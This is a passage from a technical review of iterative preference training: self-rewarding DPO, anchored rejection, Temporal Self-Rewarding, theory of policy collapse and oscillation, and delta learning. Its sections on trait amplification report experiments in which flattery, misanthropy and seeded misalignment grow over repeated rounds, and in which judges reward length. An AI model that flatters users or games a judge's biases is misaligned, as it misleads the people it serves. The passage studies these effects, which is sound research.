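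Wang and colleagues' own results show no collapse. The table tracks the ordinary self-rewarding model whose pairs they measured. GPT-4o judged the first three benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
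| MT-Bench | 4.81 | 5.33 | 5.60 | 5.74 | 5.66 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 53.0 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 54.9 | 55.0 |

The fourth round raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval win rate by 2.4 points, more than the third did. The small drop on Arena-Hard was well within the margin of error. Llama 3.1 70B also improved in its fourth round, from 34.8 to 38.9 on Arena-Hard. Still, the 8B model gained 8.3 points on AlpacaEval in the first two rounds and only 2.9 in the last two, and its maths accuracy had almost stopped rising. This looks like diminishing returns, which either a weaker signal or a model approaching the limit of its ability would explain.

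#### How similar pairs can still do harm

If similar pairs produce almost no gradient, it is odd that they can also cause likelihood displacement. The two findings are compatible because the bound limits the size of the update but not its direction. With *g* for the gradient of each log-probability, the earlier condition for displacement is equivalent to saying that a small step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

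$$g_{\text{c}} \cdot (g_{\text{c}} - g_{\text{r}})$$

Suppose the chosen response's gradient is (10, 1) and the rejected one's is (11, −1). A DPO step follows their difference, (−1, 2), which is only about a fifth as long as either gradient. The inner product of this difference with the chosen gradient is −10 + 2 = −8, so the step makes the chosen response less likely, because the difference points against the large component that the two gradients share.

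If the difference were ten times smaller, the effect would be −0.8, and for identical responses it would be zero. The most harmful pairs are therefore similar but not identical. However, if the optimiser scales small gradients back up, nearly identical pairs can still do much of the damage.

Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to which pairs are harmless, because it ignores the length of the vectors. The CHES score, which Razin and colleagues use to predict displacement, accounts for length. If the summed vectors are (10, 0) for the chosen response and (15, 0) for the rejected one, their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible. The CHES score is 150 − 100 = 50, which predicts that the chosen response's probability will fall.

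### Small gaps and noisy judges

With a perfect judge, a narrower gap would matter little, because DPO uses only the order of the two responses and the judge would still rank nearly equal answers correctly. In the formula that Pan and colleagues derived, the policy depends on the ratio of how often a response is chosen to how often it is rejected. If the chosen response is the best of seven and the rejected one the worst, this ratio depends only on the response's quality percentile among the policy's outputs. At the 60th percentile, it is (0.6/0.4)⁶, or about 11, whether the answers differ a lot in quality or only slightly.

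Real judges make errors, and these matter more as the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses narrows. Suppose the quality of the policy's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution. The best and worst of seven sampled answers then lie 2.7 standard deviations apart on average. If the standard deviation falls from 0.9 points to 0.1, the average gap falls from 2.43 points to 0.27.

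Now suppose the judge adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score. The noise in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71. For two fixed responses, the chance that the judge gets the order wrong is as follows.

| True gap | Gap divided by noise | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2.43 | 3.44 | 0.03% |
| 0.27 | 0.38 | 35% |

Out of 100 pairs with the smaller gap, about 65 push the policy in the right direction and 35 in the wrong one, so the net push equals that of about 30 correct pairs. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, the push on a response is its true win rate minus the win rate that the implicit rewards predict. That prediction is 50% at the start of a round, so the push starts at 0.15 for the smaller gap, compared with 0.50 for the larger one. It reaches zero when the margin between the implicit rewards is about 0.6, compared with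 about 8 for the larger gap.

#### Selection by noisy scores

The judge usually has to find the best and worst responses as well as put them in order. When the standard deviation of true quality is 0.1, most of the variation in the scores is noise. The highest and lowest of seven scores are then about 1.4 points apart on average, but the true quality of those two responses differs by only about 0.05. The gap between the judge's scores can therefore remain large after most of the real difference has gone.

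This also affects how to read the ninefold figure, since the policy selected the pairs and a different model measured them. With the same noise of 0.5, the true gap between the selected responses shrinks ninefold if the standard deviation falls from 0.9 to 0.22, so a fourfold loss of variety would be enough to produce that figure.

Any consistent bias in the judge also matters more when the gap is narrow. Suppose the judge adds 0.3 points to the longer response, and the longer one is worse. The longer response wins only 0.1% of the time when the true gap is 2.43, but 52% of the time when the gap is 0.27, so the judge is then rewarding length. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the 8B model's AlpacaEval answers became 42% longer over the four rounds. A bias towards length would produce this growth, though better answers may also need more space.

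#### When the judge learns from its own errors

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested the effect of wrong labels over several rounds. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety prompts, with GPT-5 as the standard for both answers and judgements. At the start, 89.9% of the model's answers were good by this standard, and its judgements agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. After three ordinary self-rewarding rounds, 92.2% of its answers were good.

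The researchers then flipped some of the correct verdicts. Flipping 5% almost eliminated the improvement. Flipping 15%, which reduced agreement with GPT-5 to 72.1%, lowered the share of good answers by 13.3 points over three rounds.

A second run used a frozen copy as the judge to test how much of this damage came from retraining the judge along with the policy. Both runs shared the same first update, after which quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge kept changing but by only 0.1 when it was frozen. Almost all the harm came from the feedback loop, in which a policy trained on bad labels then produced worse ones.

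These flips were more serious than the errors in the noise example, because reversing a verdict on safety can teach the model to prefer a dangerous answer, while misordering two nearly equal answers does little harm. The experiment shows how errors can build up in a self-rewarding loop, but not how fast they would build up if they came only from comparisons of nearly equal answers.

### How repeated rounds concentrate the policy

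Pairs also grow alike when the policy puts more and more of its probability on the same few responses. The KL penalty limits this within a round, but it starts again from zero if each round uses the latest policy as its new reference.

In the earlier example with two responses, one exact round at a β of 1 raised A's share from 50% to 73%. With a refreshed reference, a second round raises it to 88% and a third to 95%. The chance that two draws are the same rises from 50% to 61% after the first round, 79% after the second and 91% after the third. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, ten such rounds at a β of 1 give the same policy as one round at a β of 0.1.

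Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this process for any set of preferences. They work mainly with IPO, because its best policy has a simple formula, and then extend the results to DPO. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that the judge prefers response *i* to response *j*. The policy after each round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}(i) \, \exp\Big( b \sum_j P_{ij} \, \mu_t(j) \Big)$$

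The sum is the average win rate of response *i* against responses drawn from the sampling distribution μ. Two settings describe how the loop works:

- α determines the reference model, which is proportional to the current policy raised to the power α times the original reference raised to the power 1 − α. At α = 0 the reference is fixed, and at α = 1 each round refreshes it completely.
- λ is the share of sampling that comes from the current policy. The rest comes from a fixed source.

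The coefficient *b* is the inverse of DPO's β, so a larger *b* means a weaker pull towards the reference. Chen and colleagues write *b* as β, so their β of 10 corresponds to a DPO β of 0.1.

#### An example with three responses

Suppose the judge has the following preferences among responses A, B and C. Each entry is the probability that the judge prefers the response in its row to the one in its column.

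| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The policy starts by generating responses A, B and C a third of the time each, all sampling is on-policy, and *b* is 2. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C. Multiplying these by *b* and taking exponentials gives weights of 3.32, 2.72 and 2.23, so after one round the policy generates A 40% of the time, B 33% and C 27%.

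A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's against every opponent, and B's is 0.1 higher than C's. Each round's update therefore multiplies the reference's probability ratios of A to B and of B to C by e^0.2 = 1.22. These factors multiply across rounds if the reference is refreshed, but if it is fixed, every round starts from the same ratios and the policy stops changing after the first.

| Rounds | Share of A, refreshed reference | Two draws coincide, refreshed reference | Two draws coincide, fixed reference |
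|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

A pair of identical responses provides no training signal. With the refreshed reference, the share of pairs that can provide one falls from 67% to 23% after ten rounds. Drawing seven responses per prompt helps, but after ten rounds all seven are the same for 37% of prompts. A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so its near-duplicates will mostly be paraphrases or different arguments for the same conclusion. Removing exact copies from the data would not remove these.

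Partial refreshing also has a large effect. At α = 0.9, the policy in this example eventually settles at the point the fully refreshed policy reaches after ten rounds, where two draws match 77% of the time.

Concentration is sometimes desirable. If A is the correct answer to a maths problem, a good policy should nearly always write it. Concentration is more harmful when a request has many good answers or when the judge has ranked the responses wrongly.

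#### Collapse and oscillation

Chen and colleagues prove that the pattern in this example holds whenever preferences form a consistent ranking, in which a response's advantage is never smaller against a lower-ranked opponent. Bradley–Terry preferences meet this condition. With a fully refreshed reference, the probability of the top response approaches 1. Otherwise it stays below 1 but gets closer as *b*λ/(1 − α) grows.

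On-policy sampling does not contribute to collapse in the three-response example, although the expression above suggests that it would. λ makes no difference there because A's advantage over B is the same against every opponent, so a refreshed reference would concentrate the policy just as fast if all the responses came from a fixed source.

If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. When the policy mostly writes A, C wins most of its comparisons and becomes more common. B then does well against C, and A against B. With *a* for the winner's advantage over 50% (0.1 in this case), the equal mixture of the three responses is unstable under DPO if

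$$\alpha^2 + \tfrac{16}{3}\, a^2 b^2 \lambda^2 \ge 1$$

With a fully refreshed reference, any on-policy sampling makes it unstable. With a fixed reference and only on-policy sampling, it is unstable when *b* is at least 4.33 (a DPO β of 0.23 or less). The common setting of β = 0.1 falls in this range. But the analysis assumes that each round reaches its exact optimum, and real training stops well short of that.

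Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence. For IPO, it is

$$\alpha + \frac{b\lambda}{2} \, \| P - \tfrac{1}{2} \| < 1$$

where the norm measures how far the preferences are from a coin toss. In the three-response example it is 0.245, so convergence is certain if α is below about 0.76. The condition is cautious, since the policy in that example also converges at 0.9. The version for DPO is too strict to be of practical use. With four equally likely responses from the fixed source, half the sampling on-policy and a fixed reference, it would require a β of more than 128.

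#### Simulations with HelpSteer

To test the theory on more realistic preferences, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated responses for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one quality at random and turned the difference between the two ratings into a preference probability. This produced 4,924 sets of preferences with a consistent ranking and 118 with a cycle, and they left out the rest.

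They then ran the update rule for 3,000 rounds. For IPO, raising α or *b*λ made the policies more concentrated when there was a consistent ranking and the oscillations larger when there was a cycle. For DPO, *b* had the strongest effect on concentration, while α had a weaker effect on concentration and little effect on the oscillations. With both methods, more on-policy sampling left the final policies slightly less concentrated, which goes against the suggestion that such sampling drives collapse.

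The simulations tracked the probabilities of four fixed responses rather than training a language model, and they ran for far more rounds than anyone runs in practice. The cycles came from switching between qualities, not from direct comparisons by people. The results support the mathematics and suggest that the main risks are a refreshed reference and a small DPO β. It is unclear how much of the convergence in Wang and colleagues' four rounds came from this mechanism, because they did not report how often the policy repeated itself.

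### The guarantee for self-rewarding training

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a more optimistic theory. It contains a proof that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model, in the simplified setting where a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. The result concerns the share of prompts for which the final policy gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After *T* rounds with *n* pairs each, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

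$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta} \left( \sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n \, (1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}} \right)$$

κ₀ depends on the starting model and is the average of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. It is large when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the effect of a large κ₀ soon disappears. Across all prompts and rounds, *c* is the lowest probability of the top answer, and γ is the smallest logarithm of the ratio between the top answer's probability and the runner-up's.

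This guarantee is consistent with the results on collapse, because its target is concentration. A policy that always writes the same answer meets the target perfectly, even if the answer is wrong. κ₀ measures the starting model's confidence, not its accuracy. As in the earlier example with this reward, an answer that starts as the second most likely never becomes as likely as the first.

The assumptions also leave out noisy judgements. The reward is an exact number that the model computes, so no judge can put two responses in the wrong order. The loss is a regression on the difference between the two rewards, so a nearly equal pair has a target near zero. Ordinary DPO would label one response in the same pair as chosen and the other as rejected.

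The proof also requires γ to be positive in every round, which means the top answer never ties with the runner-up. Exact ties are rare, as the paper argues, but near-ties weaken the guarantee considerably. If a single prompt has a top answer at 50.5% and a runner-up at 49.5%, γ is at most 0.02, which makes the limit at least 50 times larger than at γ = 1. Long answers also weaken the guarantee. A 100-token response in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 0.00003. If *c* is that small, then even with γ at 1 and δ at 0.5, it takes about 150,000 pairs per round to bring the limit below 100%.

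Hwang and Hwang reach a less hopeful conclusion about a similar method, test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model samples a group of answers to each problem and receives a reward for those that agree with the majority. They analyse a mathematical model of a single problem, with a closely related reward for agreement. They prove that almost every starting policy converges to the answer that was most common at the start unless there is enough exploration, meaning any term in the reward or loss that keeps the policy spread over many answers. A term that treats all answers alike can keep a correct minority answer among the samples, but it cannot make that answer the majority.

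In their experiments with a small Qwen maths model on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented the collapse when they added it before GRPO normalised the rewards. More correct answers remained among the model's samples, so it solved more problems within 32 attempts, but its single answers were less accurate than without the bonus.

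## Taking rejected responses from an earlier model and chosen ones from the next

If the latest policy's worst responses are nearly as good as its best, trainers can take rejected responses from a weaker model, such as the one from which training began. Its responses stay the same while the policy improves. Wang and colleagues, who measured the shrinking gap, propose this as part of a method called Temporal Self-Rewarding, and call it anchored rejection. Their method also takes chosen responses from a temporary model that is one training run ahead of the current policy.

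### The two phases of a round

Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 answered questions and 1,871 examples of judging produces the initial model. Each round then uses a new set of 5,000 prompts. The first phase builds anchored pairs and uses them to train the temporary model:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses to every prompt.
2. The current model scores all 14 responses out of five.
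3. The current model's highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one.
4. The initial model's lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one, but only if it scores strictly lower than the current model's worst. Otherwise the current model's worst response takes that place.
5. DPO on these pairs, starting from the current model, produces the temporary model.

The second phase looks for better chosen responses:

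1. The temporary model writes seven responses to each of the same prompts, and the current model scores them.
2. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen response from the first phase, it replaces that response. The rejected response stays the same.
3. DPO on the new pairs, again starting from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

Both phases drop any pair in which the chosen response does not outscore the rejected one. The temporary model is not used after the second phase.

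Here is one prompt in the second round, with invented scores.

| Written by | Scores from the current model | Use in the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 3, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 3 | The 4 is chosen in phase one |
| Initial model | 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3, 2 | The 1 is rejected in both phases |
| Temporary model | 4, 3, 4, 5, 3, 4, 4 | The 5 is chosen in phase two |

Ordinary self-rewarding would pair the current model's response that scored 4 with its response that scored 2. Anchoring widens the gap from two points to three, and the temporary model widens it to four. If the initial model's worst response had also scored 2, the current model's 2 would have remained the rejected response. Such ties are probably common on a five-point scale, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many rejected responses came from the initial model.

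The wider gap helps mainly because a noisy judge is less likely to rank the two responses in the wrong order. The content of the pair also changes, so the model now learns to move away from the initial model's mistakes and towards answers it could not yet write reliably.

The temporary model writes the responses, and the current model scores them. Training has just made the temporary model more likely to write what the current model scores highly, so a score of 5 in the second phase may reflect a better answer or just a closer match to the current model's biases.

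### Results on five models

With Llama 3.1 8B, two rounds of Temporal Self-Rewarding reached a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Correcting for length narrows the gap from 9.8 points to 8.0. The table gives the results after each method's last round, with ordinary self-rewarding first.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
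|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.4 → 8.2 | 3.4 → 3.4 | 2.3 → 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 → 29.4 | 19.9 → 27.9 | 8.8 → 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9 → 33.7 | 35.6 → 38.7 | 38.9 → 40.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.1 → 35.9 | 21.5 → 34.0 | 21.5 → 34.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 → 35.2 | 25.5 → 30.6 | 12.8 → 15.7 |

The gain was much smaller at 70B, where the 1.2 points on Arena-Hard may well be noise. Ordinary self-rewarding was still improving quickly at that size, so the new method may have had less lost signal to restore. At 3B, the plain win rate more than doubled while the length-controlled rate hardly changed, which suggests that the model mainly learned to write longer answers.

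The 8B model's AlpacaEval answers also grew longer, by 56% compared with before DPO, against 42% under ordinary self-rewarding. The length correction should remove much of the advantage this gives, but a judge can also give higher scores for features that tend to come with length, such as extra headings or examples.

Temporal Self-Rewarding produced smaller gains on tests of maths, coding and knowledge. After the last round, the 8B model trained this way had an accuracy of 56.3% on GSM8K, compared with 55.0% for ordinary self-rewarding, and 54.4% on TruthfulQA, compared with 51.8%. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, it scored 26.2% compared with 23.8%, a difference of four problems out of 164. Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

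Wang and colleagues also tested the opposite arrangement, SPIN, in which the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones improve with the policy. After four rounds of SPIN, the 8B model's length-controlled win rate had risen only from 8.7% to 8.9%.

Each round of Temporal Self-Rewarding includes two DPO runs, so comparing two of its rounds with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding is meant to equalise computation. Training does take about the same computation, but each round of the new method also requires 21 responses and 21 judgements per prompt. If ordinary self-rewarding samples seven responses per prompt, its four rounds require 140,000 responses, while two rounds of the new method require 210,000. However, the new method needs only half as many prompts.

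In the ICML 2026 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues extend the method to online reinforcement learning on maths problems and report that it helped there too.

### How much the past and future models contribute

To separate the effects of the method's two parts, Wang and colleagues ran a version with the anchor but no temporary model. This version takes one DPO run per round. The table compares the three methods on Llama 3.1 8B after the same number of DPO runs.

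| DPO runs | Method | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Self-rewarding, two rounds | 15.71 | 17.00 | 7.7 |
| 2 | Anchor only, two rounds | 19.69 | 20.96 | 10.2 |
| 2 | Full method, one round | 19.07 | 20.48 | 11.3 |
| 4 | Self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.69 | 19.92 | 8.8 |
| 4 | Anchor only, four rounds | 29.06 | 25.73 | 13.4 |
| 4 | Full method, two rounds | 29.44 | 27.94 | 14.6 |

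After four runs, the anchor alone accounts for 9.4 of the 9.8 points gained in plain win rate and 5.8 of the 8.0 points gained in length-controlled win rate. The temporary model adds the remaining 0.4 and 2.2 points, and its 1.2-point gain on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error. For a team with a fixed training budget and plenty of prompts, anchored rejection therefore gives most of the benefit with a simpler procedure.

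The temporary model seems to help more when there are few prompts. Two full rounds reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.94%, compared with 20.96% for two rounds with only the anchor on the same number of prompts.

The first round also shows roughly how much the temporary model contributes by itself. The current model is still the initial model in that round, so anchoring only means picking the worst of 14 responses instead of the worst of seven. As expected, this made little difference to the length-controlled win rate, which was 14.35% with the anchor and 13.29% without it. Adding the temporary model raised the win rate to 20.48%, but required a second DPO run.

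The paper's ablation table gives 24.08% for the same model instead of 20.48%. This is probably an error, because the main results and two appendix tables all give 20.48%, and every other figure for that model agrees. If 24.08% were correct, one full round would be 3.1 points better than two anchored rounds instead of slightly worse.

The anchor's large effect need not conflict with the earlier finding by Pan and colleagues that the quality of rejected responses matters little. They trained for a single round on pairs with fairly wide score gaps, whereas anchoring helps most in later rounds, when the gap has narrowed.

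Wang and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. The method amplifies the improvement from self-rewarding, so it would not work if self-rewarding failed to improve the model at all. They also did not combine it with methods that train the model to judge better, such as Meta-Rewarding.

### Anchoring to the initial model without a judge

A variant of SPIN uses the same anchor. T-SPIN, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, propose, uses three responses to each prompt: the dataset's answer, the latest policy's own answer and one from the initial model. It has no reference model. With *a* and *b* as positive constants, one form of the loss is

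$$-\log \sigma\left( a \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{data}} \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{own}} \mid x)} \right) - b \log \sigma\left( a \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{own}} \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{initial}} \mid x)} \right)$$

The first term favours the dataset's answer over the policy's, as in SPIN. The second favours the latest policy's answer over the initial model's. When the policy's answers become indistinguishable from the dataset's, the first term no longer provides a training signal, but the second still does. In tests on Zephyr 7B and Mistral 7B, T-SPIN improved more steadily than SPIN over successive rounds.

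The second term relies on the latest policy's answers being better than the initial model's, but no judge checks this for individual pairs. The term also keeps pushing the policy away from its starting point even after the policy has matched the dataset.

### How anchoring can amplify a trait

These pairs teach the model to exaggerate whatever distinguishes it from the initial model, which may be higher quality or a habit it picked up by accident.

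The earlier formula for DPO's best policy shows how this works. Suppose the latest policy writes every chosen response, the initial model writes every rejected one, and each round uses the latest policy as its reference. The best next policy is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the initial model. Any response that has become more common since the start becomes more common still, and the ratio is larger in the next round.

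Suppose 10% of the initial model's responses and 20% of the latest policy's flatter the user, and the two models are otherwise the same. With β at 1, exact rounds would change the share of flattering responses as follows.

| Arrangement | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the latest policy, reject the initial model's responses | 20% | 36% | 74% | 99% |
| Continue from the latest policy, reject the previous policy's responses | 20% | 36% | 56% | 74% |
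| Restart from the initial model, reject the initial model's responses | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the last arrangement, the initial model is also the reference, so its probabilities cancel and the new policy reproduces the latest one, but only when β is 1. At the common setting of 0.1, a single exact round would raise the share to more than 99% even after a restart. Real training stops well short of this, so only an experiment can show whether restarting prevents amplification in practice.

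### Seeded traits over several rounds

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested these arrangements on Qwen3 4B Instruct. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They seeded the model with one of four traits:

- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- "bliss", a mystical and emotionally effusive tone
- misanthropy
- misalignment, with examples such as advice to put a whole bonus into a single technology start-up

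A first round of DPO on 100 pairs seeded the trait. The chosen responses came from a dataset that showed the trait, and the rejected ones came from the initial model. In each later round, the latest model generated all the chosen responses and the initial model generated all the rejected ones. No judge compared their quality. The setup represents users who always prefer the newest model.

Each later round used between 40 and 160 pairs, with β between 0.025 and 0.4. The prompts were open-ended requests for advice about work, health and other personal matters. GPT-4o-mini then scored each model's answers to 12 questions for the trait and for coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100.

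#### Continuing and restarting

When each round continued from the latest weights, lucky and bliss grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. Lucky grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round. After seeding, the judge's scores for lucky and bliss were close to the initial model's, but later rounds raised them, in some runs to an extreme level. A trait can therefore be too weak for an evaluation to detect after one round and still become obvious several rounds later.

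The traits mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the initial weights. Roe and colleagues found an exception when they combined a constant learning rate with a large set of pairs, but the scores still stopped rising after the second round. A likely reason for the limited growth is that short training can move the model only so far in each round, and restarting keeps these changes from accumulating. The restarted runs also used the initial model as the reference, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the reference.

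The researchers also trained the same model repeatedly on documents it had written, without any rejected responses, and found no significant amplification. Amplification seems to require both continuing from the latest weights and using rejected responses from an earlier model.

That earlier model need not be the initial one. In a variant of the lucky experiment, the rejected responses came from the model one round older than the one that wrote the chosen responses, and the trait still grew reliably. Using more recent rejected responses therefore does not dependably prevent amplification, although the formula suggests that it should slow the growth.

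Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many DPO rounds build on one another. Restarting may also throw away useful improvements, but their experiment did not measure this.

#### Coherence and variety

Coherence scores stayed high in most runs where lucky grew. They fell sharply in three runs that combined many pairs with a small β (120 pairs at 0.025, and 160 pairs at both 0.025 and 0.05).

The score did not reflect all of the damage. In one continued DPO run, the average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth round. One bliss model answered a question about panic with a string of short sentences such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Each sentence is grammatical, which may be why the judge did not mark the answers down much.

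The researchers also measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a response. It rose as the "lucky" trait grew, so the model was not simply converging on a few stock answers. In the three runs that lost coherence, the branching factor dropped sharply after the second or third round. A check for repeated answers would therefore have caught the worst runs but not the trait's ordinary growth.

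These experiments used small datasets, a single 4-billion-parameter model for DPO, and seed examples with extreme versions of each trait. They show that the mechanism can work in a real language model, but the rate of growth could be very different in a full-scale training run.

### What difference a judge makes

Temporal Self-Rewarding also continues from the latest weights and uses the latest policy as its reference. The seeded traits grew under the same conditions. The main difference is that Temporal Self-Rewarding has a judge, and whether the judge limits that growth depends on how it scores responses that show the trait.

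In the flattery example, suppose the judge ignores flattery completely. In ordinary self-rewarding, both responses come from the latest policy, so 16% of pairs have flattery only in the chosen response and 16% only in the rejected one, and the two effects cancel. If every rejected response comes from the initial model instead, the figures are 18% and 8%, so 69% of the pairs that differ in flattery have it in the chosen response. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that with two fixed sources of responses, any trait whose frequency differs between them helps to predict which response is chosen.

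A judge that penalises flattery could reverse this effect, because it can pick a response without flattery from the policy's seven. A judge that rewards flattery would speed up its growth. In Temporal Self-Rewarding the policy is its own judge, so its judgements may change as its style does. The study by Roe and colleagues is therefore a reasonable guide to traits that the judge ignores, but it probably overstates the growth of traits the judge penalises and understates the growth of traits the judge rewards.

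Length is the only trait of this sort that Wang and colleagues report. It increases more under Temporal Self-Rewarding, as expected if anchoring amplified a habit of writing longer answers, but a judge biased towards length could produce the same pattern.

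## Pairing a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's

Anchored rejection takes its weak responses from an earlier version of the policy. Trainers can also take both responses from other models, using a stronger model's response as the chosen one and a weaker model's as the rejected one. The method needs no judge because the stronger model's response is always treated as better. Since the policy writes neither response, the gap in quality between them does not shrink as the policy improves.

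Both generators can be worse than the model they help to train. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference in quality within a pair, which they call the delta, can be enough to improve a policy, even when the chosen response is no better than what the policy already writes. Fine-tuning on such chosen responses would either not help or do harm, but DPO on the same pairs can still make the policy better than the chosen responses.

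### An experiment with bold headings

Geng and colleagues first tested this on a trait that is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's answers averaged 5.9 sections with bold headings. The researchers built a set of answers with known numbers of headings, trained the model on them in several ways, and counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
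| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

The model originally wrote more than three headings per answer, so training it to imitate answers with three lowered the count. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the count to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. The runs with equal or reversed pairs show that the increase came from the difference between the two answers, not from DPO in general.

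The pairs trained the model to change its answers in a particular way but set no limit on how far the change should go. This is useful if the change makes the answers more accurate, but harmful if it adds more headings.

The effect on general quality was much smaller. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while fine-tuning on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. In another test, both responses in each pair came from older and weaker models. DPO raised the average to 64.5, while fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered it to 56.1. Gains of about half a point may be partly noise, but fine-tuning on the preferred answers clearly did worse.

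### How two poor guides can give a good direction

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the ideal one, say (1, 0).

| | Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | (0.8, 0.6) | 80% |
| Stronger generator | (0.6, 0.8) | 70% |
| Weaker generator | (0.3, 0.95) | 60% |

Adding the stronger generator's vector to the policy's gives (1.4, 1.4), which lowers the accuracy to 75%. Adding the stronger generator's vector minus the weaker's, (0.3, −0.15), gives (1.1, 0.45) and raises the accuracy to 88%. The two generators have similar errors in the second coordinate, so the subtraction removes most of the error.

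This depends on how their errors are related. If the weaker generator were at (0.3, −0.95), it would still be 60% accurate, but adding the difference would reduce the policy's accuracy to 64%. According to the theorem, such cases are rare when the vectors have many coordinates, because the generators' errors are then almost unrelated to the policy's. With these three accuracies and more than 2,000 coordinates, at least 90% of generator pairs can improve the policy.

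The proof assumes that the generators' errors point in random directions. Real language models learn from similar text, so they may share habits. The later results on sycophancy and style suggest that this assumption matters.

### Matching Tülu 3 with small generators

The largest test used Tülu 3, an open training recipe. Its preference data came from strong models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored the responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, but replaced the responses with ones from two small models in the same family. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

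| Source of the pairs | Chosen generator's own score | Rejected generator's own score | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data, and generating its responses took about 6% as much computation. Its 0.4-point lead comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2.0. On the other ten benchmarks, both policies average 66.1, which is 4.4 points above the starting policy.

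Using model size instead of a judge to label the pairs worked well here. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

#### How large a gap, and how good a chosen response

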